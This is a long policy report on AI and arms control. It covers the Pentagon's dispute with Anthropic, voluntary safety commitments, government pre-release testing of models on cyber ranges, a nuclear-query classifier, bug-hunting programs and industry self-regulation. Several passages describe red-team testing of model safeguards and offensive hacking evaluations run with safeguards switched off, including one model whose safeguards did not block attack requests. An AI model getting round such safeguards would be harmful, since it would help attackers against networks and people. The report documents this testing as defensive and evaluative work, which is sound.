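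The refusal and the public argument happened within the same few weeks, so the timing alone doesn't show which one caused the designation. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a greater risk. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because under it Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting the contract term. Officials may have had both motives.

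### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. "Manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it too referred to deliberate subversion by deception. She wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. Because she found that the law did not authorize the designation, she did not decide the free speech question.

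Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes ordinary licensing terms risky for defense suppliers. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

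On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. The panel had considered any failure to give notice harmless because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and did not change the Pentagon's mind.

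The petition was still pending on November 20, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the broader law stands.

### What rivals accepted and what the military lost

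Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The wording it published barred the weapons use only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software, which could give it more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In a leaked Anthropic memo, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard earlier that week.

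Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in a personal capacity. Their employers were still available to the Pentagon as alternative suppliers.

The military does not seem to have lost access to advanced AI, but it did not replace Claude immediately. Trump's order allowed six months for the change. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that government employees and contractors kept using the model after Lin's March order. In April, news reports cited in the California case said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

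The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed around the start of September. It is unclear how much work had moved to other models by then, or whether they did it as well as Claude had. Anthropic kept its policy, but its limits cannot restrain an agency that uses another company's model. The policy's effect on the military now depends on whether other suppliers insist on similar limits.

### Who should decide?

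The government's best argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate the Pentagon, but the public has no such power over Anthropic's executives. If every supplier set its own limits on military use, officers might have to work out which of several private policies applied to an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

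Armed forces also need to know that their equipment will work. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that the government feared Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into its products based on its own moral views, which could endanger troops and civilians. Ending a contract would not fully remove this risk, because other contractors' software also contained Claude. A government that has lost confidence in a component therefore has some reason to exclude it from those products too.

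This does not justify everything the Pentagon did. A ban on using Claude in sensitive military systems addresses the risk fairly directly. The Pentagon went beyond that risk when it told every defense contractor to end all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and Lin struck that order down. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, a less drastic way to deal with a vendor whose terms it could not accept.

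The case for Anthropic rests partly on a seller's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. If Anthropic believes Claude cannot reliably select targets, allowing that use could endanger soldiers and civilians. The government can test the model itself, but it knows less about how the model was trained.

The argument is strongest where "lawful" sets a weak limit. Amodei pointed out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone, at a scale that was impractical when people had to do the work. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite the policy.

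Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was accurate, accepting Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out few operations the military planned. But the Pentagon would still have had to argue with a supplier about what counted as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare, possibly during an operation.

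A clear statute would settle more of this than a contract can. If Congress defined the prohibited uses, the same limits would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought, and courts or inspectors general would interpret them, rather than a vendor's executives. Without such a statute, the D.C. Circuit's reading gives suppliers a reason to leave such limits out of their contracts, or not to sell to the military at all.

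## What have AI developers and governments done together against weapons misuse?

Developers and governments have made several arrangements meant to stop AI models from helping people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, worked with Anthropic on software that detects when someone is trying to get weapons advice from its model, Claude. This work had already taken place when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude. British and American government testers examine some models before release, and some competing developers have agreed to warn each other about dangers. The work has exposed weaknesses that companies then fixed. But developers decide which unreleased models to submit, set their own danger thresholds, and make the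 final decision on release.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. The commitment closest to arms control was to have staff and outside experts test new models before release for dangers that included help with hacking and with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Other commitments, such as labeling AI-generated images, had little to do with weapons.

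At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework with thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model below those thresholds, the company would not develop or release it. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and companies from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. This promise was stronger than the White House one because keeping it could mean abandoning a product. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

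Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers and be more open about what the models can do. Their promises overlap with those of Western companies, but no joint body checks both groups.

### How companies scored

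In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to grade 16 companies' compliance with the eight White House commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

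This method favors companies that publish a lot. A developer with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, so the 17 percent figure shows how little outsiders can confirm, and actual security may be better. The overall average also combines weapons testing with unrelated matters such as image labels.

Another study, by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, found in late 2025 that 12 companies had published the frameworks promised in Seoul. The researchers graded the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices in the other frameworks would still have scored only 52 percent. The scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies follow them.

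There is some evidence that the thresholds affected what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It did so even though such safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists.

*The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew a safety commitment in February 2026. Earlier versions of its safety policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate before a model crossed a threshold. The new version replaced this commitment with explicitly non-binding public goals, though it added regular risk reports and outside review in high-risk cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it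 did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic also signed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, replied that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing for stronger regulation.

### How government testing works

Two government bodies do most of the published testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems over about two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI, then under another name, access to major new models before and after release.

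A test before release usually goes through four stages:

1. The developer gives the institute access to the model. It may also provide a version with the safeguards switched off, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do and not just what it will agree to do.
2. The testers set tasks. To measure hacking ability, they use a "range", a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. They can also test the safeguards separately, by trying to get a protected model to give dangerous help.
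3. The institute tells the developer what it found, and publishes some of the results.
4. The developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, limit who can use the model, or release it as it is. Neither institute can block a launch.

Testing the safeguards has produced the most direct improvements. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it identifies specific faults and repairs, which is rare among arms control partnerships. If a model's safeguards against biological misuse fail, an attacker who needs made-to-order DNA may still have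 to get past a supplier's screening.

### OpenAI's models and the hardest British test

Government tests of hacking ability have had trouble keeping up with the models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

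The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find, but this one had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

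| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

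The test overstates what an ordinary customer could do with these models. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The result is still a fair warning about what could happen if someone stole the weights or got around the safeguards.

The British institute also said its test results supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. Outside confirmation of a rating is valuable because a company might be tempted to rate its model as less dangerous than it is.

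Despite the rating, OpenAI launched the model about a week after the institute tested an early version from November 10 to 13, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. The public report came out roughly two weeks after the launch. Because it measures what the model can do without its safeguards, it does not show how well they work. The institute expects to test other companies' advanced models, but until then its results cannot show whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors'.

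### A filter for nuclear questions

Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic could easily detect on its own when people were asking Claude for help building a nuclear weapon. The government knows which questions would help someone build one, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but it lacks the government's weapons expertise and has promised its users privacy.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working together in 2024, when NNSA specialists tested Claude in a classified setting to see whether it revealed dangerous nuclear information. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two categories. To avoid giving the government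 real conversations, the company tested the classifier on several hundred invented ones. It caught 94.8 percent of those about weapons and raised no false alarms. Anthropic announced the project in August 2025, when the classifier was already checking part of Claude's traffic.

The result is promising but preliminary, because a few hundred invented conversations can't show how often the classifier will make mistakes across millions of real ones. When Anthropic began using it, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, at a time when events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic found that it could correct many of these errors by looking at a conversation in context. The classifier also missed 5.2 percent of the dangerous test conversations, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

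Like managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the filter lets two parties work together without revealing all their secrets. But no outside inspector checks it, and Anthropic could change it or turn it off.

### Warnings between competitors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new abilities. A company that finds a way around its own safeguards can then alert the others before anyone tries it on their models. Anthropic also said it would share its approach to the nuclear filter with the Forum's members, so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA.

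It is difficult to judge how much the exchange of warnings has achieved. Publishing the warnings would help attackers, but while they stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's members are sharing a great deal or almost nothing. None of the agreement's six founding parties was Chinese, and Elon Musk's xAI was not among them. Exchanging warnings also doesn't oblige anyone to act on them.

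### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source projects access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic probably lost sales by withholding its most capable model from most customers, but the program brought it publicity and partnerships with large firms.

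This gave defenders only a brief advantage. Within weeks, the British institute found that an OpenAI model had caught up, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. The institute attributed the rise in hacking ability partly to general improvements in programming and working independently. Developers therefore cannot easily avoid it by not training models for hacking, and withholding a model may only delay the spread of these abilities until competitors' models improve.

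Anthropic has since widened access. In October 2026 it merged Glasswing and another program into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In November it released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working on security or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic decides which of them qualify.

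### Many flaws found, few fixed

A head start for defenders helps only if they use it to repair software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source programs, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On November 2 Anthropic counted 37,966 findings in all, of which the ledger listed 7,349:

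| Status in the public ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The gap between findings and fixes has been growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

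The figure of 217 is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of Garrity's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, notes that the company also counted 629 flaws that maintainers had published fixes for, whether or not they had replied to the report. That is about 12 percent of the roughly 5,100 flaws Anthropic had reported. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may also have used the model to fix their own products without announcing it, and the ledger does not cover those fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the argument, but KIberblick found that its individual numbers were correct.

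People cannot check and repair software flaws as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he and his colleagues published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision.

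In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time to fix flaws before disclosing them, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline may make sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws, but it increases the risk that Anthropic will publish details before maintainers have fixed the flaw. So far there is little sign that attackers have benefited. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with finding, it knew of only two that anyone had exploited.

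### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so it cannot choose who uses the model or recall the copies that people download.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) after Moonshot made the model available on July 16 but before it was due to publish the weights. TechInformed reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails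 frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block requests for help with such attacks.

If this range was comparable to The Last Ones, K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That would put the open model about five months behind. The estimate fits the British institute's finding, from tests earlier in 2026, that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. The joint test gave governments advance warning but no power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

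Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the decision with growing fears that AI could make hacking much easier. Removing this material has an advantage over adding a refusal, because a user can't simply switch on an ability the model never learned, though a skilled user might still be able to teach the model that ability.

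Moonshot's attempt to reduce its model's hacking skills had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so the new model was still more than twice as successful as the one it replaced. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a competing open model, solved 85.7 percent, so anyone seeking a slightly better hacking tool could download that instead.

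Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test where it could have led its Chinese rival, and published the figure, though no treaty or arms control body required it to. It is unclear whether the British and American assessment of K3 influenced the decision. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington at the time over its alleged use of banned computer chips.

### Nobody can order a developer to stop

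The institutes' influence over closed models depends on the developers' consent. A company that dislikes a finding could give testers less time or a less capable version of its next model. Testers therefore have some reason to avoid a public dispute, though the British institute's blunt report on OpenAI suggests that this has not stopped it from publishing unwelcome results.

International bodies have even less authority. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague has studied AI and wants to work with developers, but Sofi points out that it cannot make a company submit its tests for review or consult inspectors before releasing a model. Anthropic has advertised for a manager to deal with chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. Sofi compares these employees to treaty inspectors, except that they answer to company executives. Sofi also argues that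 developers have concentrated on pandemics and given less systematic attention to chemical and radiological weapons, which may be easier for an attacker to get.

Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, and a New York law will add similar duties in 2027. None of these laws specifically requires developers to give outside experts their tests for weapons risks.

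Even inspectors with full authority would face a technical problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No equivalent instrument exists for detecting dangerous behavior in AI models in advance. A successful attack in a test shows that a model has an ability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers asked the wrong way or gave up too early. A ban on models above a certain level of danger would therefore be difficult to verify.

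### The case for cooperation without a treaty

The best argument for these arrangements is that they already exist and can roughly keep up with the technology. The British institute built a new range in five months and tested an unreleased model in four days. In contrast, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all mention of AI from the draft, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

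Cooperation also gives governments access that a treaty might not. Developers have let testers use unreleased models with the safeguards removed. Many would probably resist giving that access to inspectors from an international body that included rival states. A government can also pass on what it learns to people who need it. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately. Testers can replace a range once models have beaten it, whereas a treaty negotiated in 2023 might have set limits that made little sense by 2026.

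This work is closer to the confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz describe than to a weapons ban. During the Cold War, such measures reduced danger through openness and cooperation, without requiring either side to give up weapons. Government testing similarly shows officials what the models can do. But the Cold War measures were between adversaries, while most of this testing takes place between companies and friendly governments. It gives China no assurance about American models, and it gives the United States little about Chinese models until their developers release them.

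Shaw and colleagues want a permanent forum for developers, governments and weapons experts to discuss such risks before a model is in use. They argue that early contact between companies and governments offers the best chance of technically sound rules. Their center plans a second conference in April 2027 with UNIDIR and a research group at Berkeley. It hopes to bring in companies and investors that do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

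## Why do companies take part, and when do they stop?

Companies accept limits most readily when these cost little or when competitors must accept them too. Well-known firms sometimes go further on their own because a scandal would hurt them more. Studies of the chemical industry suggest that companies also join voluntary programs for the protection that membership gives, without changing their conduct much. Rivals could share the cost of restraint by agreeing on it, but competition law may forbid this.

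### What a company gains and loses

Firms in the same industry partly share a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, finds that such codes emerged only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or considered unsafe.

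A company that joins a code can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice if it faces a claim for damage. It may head off a stricter law, or get a say in writing one, as chemical makers did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some fund managers favor companies that adopt these codes, and employees can push for restraint from inside, as Google's did over Project Maven. Governments can also offer access to a market. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) sees this as a way to get Chinese DNA suppliers to screen. Some executives may also believe that their product is too dangerous to sell to everyone.

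The cost of compliance, the sales lost to less careful competitors, and the risk that inspectors will learn trade secrets all discourage companies from taking part. A government can also punish a company it buys from for showing restraint, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A DNA supplier has annual sales of 100 and a profit of 20. Screening costs 2 percent of sales. If the supplier screens and its rivals do not, it loses a tenth of its customers and its other costs fall in proportion.

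| | Sales | Profit before screening | Cost of screening | Final profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody screens | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | – |
| The supplier screens alone | 90 | 18 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Everyone has to screen | 100 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2 |

More than half of the 3.8 loss comes from the customers who leave, and a law that applied to every supplier would prevent that part.

The supplier's decision depends on how much it values restraint, including benefits such as a better reputation and a clear conscience. If restraint is worth 3, the supplier will not screen alone, because doing so would leave it 0.8 worse off. But it will support a binding rule, which would leave it 1 better off. If restraint is worth 5, as it may be for a famous firm, the supplier will screen with or without a binding rule. It would still benefit from the rule, which would raise its profit from 16.2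 to 18.

By the same arithmetic, a supplier that values restraint at 5 stops when it loses more than a sixth of its customers, because screening alone then costs more than it is worth. At a value of 3, it stops when it loses more than one customer in eighteen. A company may also stop because restraint becomes less valuable to it, for example when public attention moves elsewhere. Either change might help explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, although its executives gave other reasons.

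Real companies have fixed costs, such as rent and equipment, that do not fall when customers leave. If half of the supplier's original costs were fixed, screening alone would cost it 7.8, and even the famous firm would wait for a law. The example also assumes that restraint is worth the same to a company whether or not its rivals join in. A supplier that mainly wants to prevent an attack might value a binding rule more, since its own screening does little good if an attacker can order elsewhere.

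### Free riders

A supplier that does not screen is a free rider. It saves the 2 percent, gains some of the customers who left the careful supplier, and benefits from any trust that supplier earns for the industry. If it sells to the wrong person, its competitors share the damage. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, makes this point about pollution, where one firm's failure often harms the whole industry.

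Large firms have more reason to put up with free riders. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that improving it could be worthwhile even if others contributed nothing. This may partly explain why the largest DNA suppliers screen more consistently than small ones.

Some companies may also join a program to free-ride on it. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to look like good ones, and moral hazard when members adopt the rules on paper but don't follow them. Both are more likely when nobody checks whether members comply.

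### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that American chemical makers created in October 1989, five years after the gas leak at Bhopal. Their trade association made it a condition of membership, but a member of the association's board called the program a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had six codes with more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and sent in a yearly assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive.

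King and Lenox tested the results using the toxic-release reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

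Larger companies, chemical specialists and companies with well-known names were more likely to belong, as the incentive account predicts. But so were companies that polluted more than others in their branch, which had the most to learn from other members and the most to gain from looking responsible.

Members did not cut emissions faster than other companies. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, relative to their branch of the industry. In another, which controls for lasting differences between firms, the program had no significant effect. The second model relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to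 companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions look higher by comparison.

Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that joined were already finding it hard to reduce pollution, comparing members with non-members would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting a company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. If local pressure made Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the program would become cheaper for the whole company, but pollution at its Louisiana plant would not directly change.

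With this correction, the results were worse for the program. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress. The method makes the debatable assumption that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. Still, neither study found that members did better than non-members.

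### Do outside checks help?

The industry changed the program after this criticism. By October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 all members had to get third-party certification.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or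 severity of accidents.

Andrew King is more positive in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that his study with Lenox helped bring about the reforms, and that later research seemed to show benefits, with members becoming more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it provides little evidence of the new rule's effect, and the later studies are better evidence.

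*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), published by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, records a 45 percent fall in members' sulfur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2 percent rise in hazardous air pollutants, with more facilities reporting. It does not compare members with companies outside the program, so its figures cannot show whether the program caused these changes.

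Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also punish a plant that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. So an auditor may achieve little unless someone can act on a bad report. The federal tests planned for DNA suppliers would put some similar pressure on them, because a supplier that failed could lose customers with government funding.

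King and Lenox add that chemical companies were protecting their reputation, whereas fishermen who limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on. A trade association can improve its members' reputation through publicity without fixing the underlying problem. Most companies in arms control are more like the chemical companies, because selling to a dangerous customer harms them mainly if people find out.

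### DNA suppliers that want a law

If the incentive account is right, suppliers that already screen will want a law requiring their competitors to do the same. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) offers some support for this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group where Hovde and Weathers work, published the paper the day before senators introduced S. 3741. Franz works at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

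Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA suppliers and scientists who buy from them. Nearly all said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. Suppliers worried that they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders a supplier would question. A clear standard might therefore make screening less of a burden, as well as stop customers from leaving to avoid screening.

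The paper also says that many in the industry favor compulsory screening, but its evidence is weak. According to a footnote, the claim comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for screening legislation, and the paper does not say how many were held. The paper shows why some suppliers want a law, but it cannot show how common that view is or what suppliers that do not screen think.

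Some DNA suppliers are probably more tempted to free ride than others. Suppliers of long or complex DNA compete largely on what they can make, and screening is a small part of their costs. Four companies control much of the trade in bulk DNA, where price matters more. Several researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China.

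Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. Most of that benefit goes to the public, which would suffer in a pandemic, so a supplier can lose money on screening even when the benefits to the country exceed the cost.

### When rivals may not agree

AI developers face a similar problem. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic corresponds to the supplier in the example that values restraint at 3. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement between developers to do this might be illegal.

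The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement. Safety may not be a defense, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

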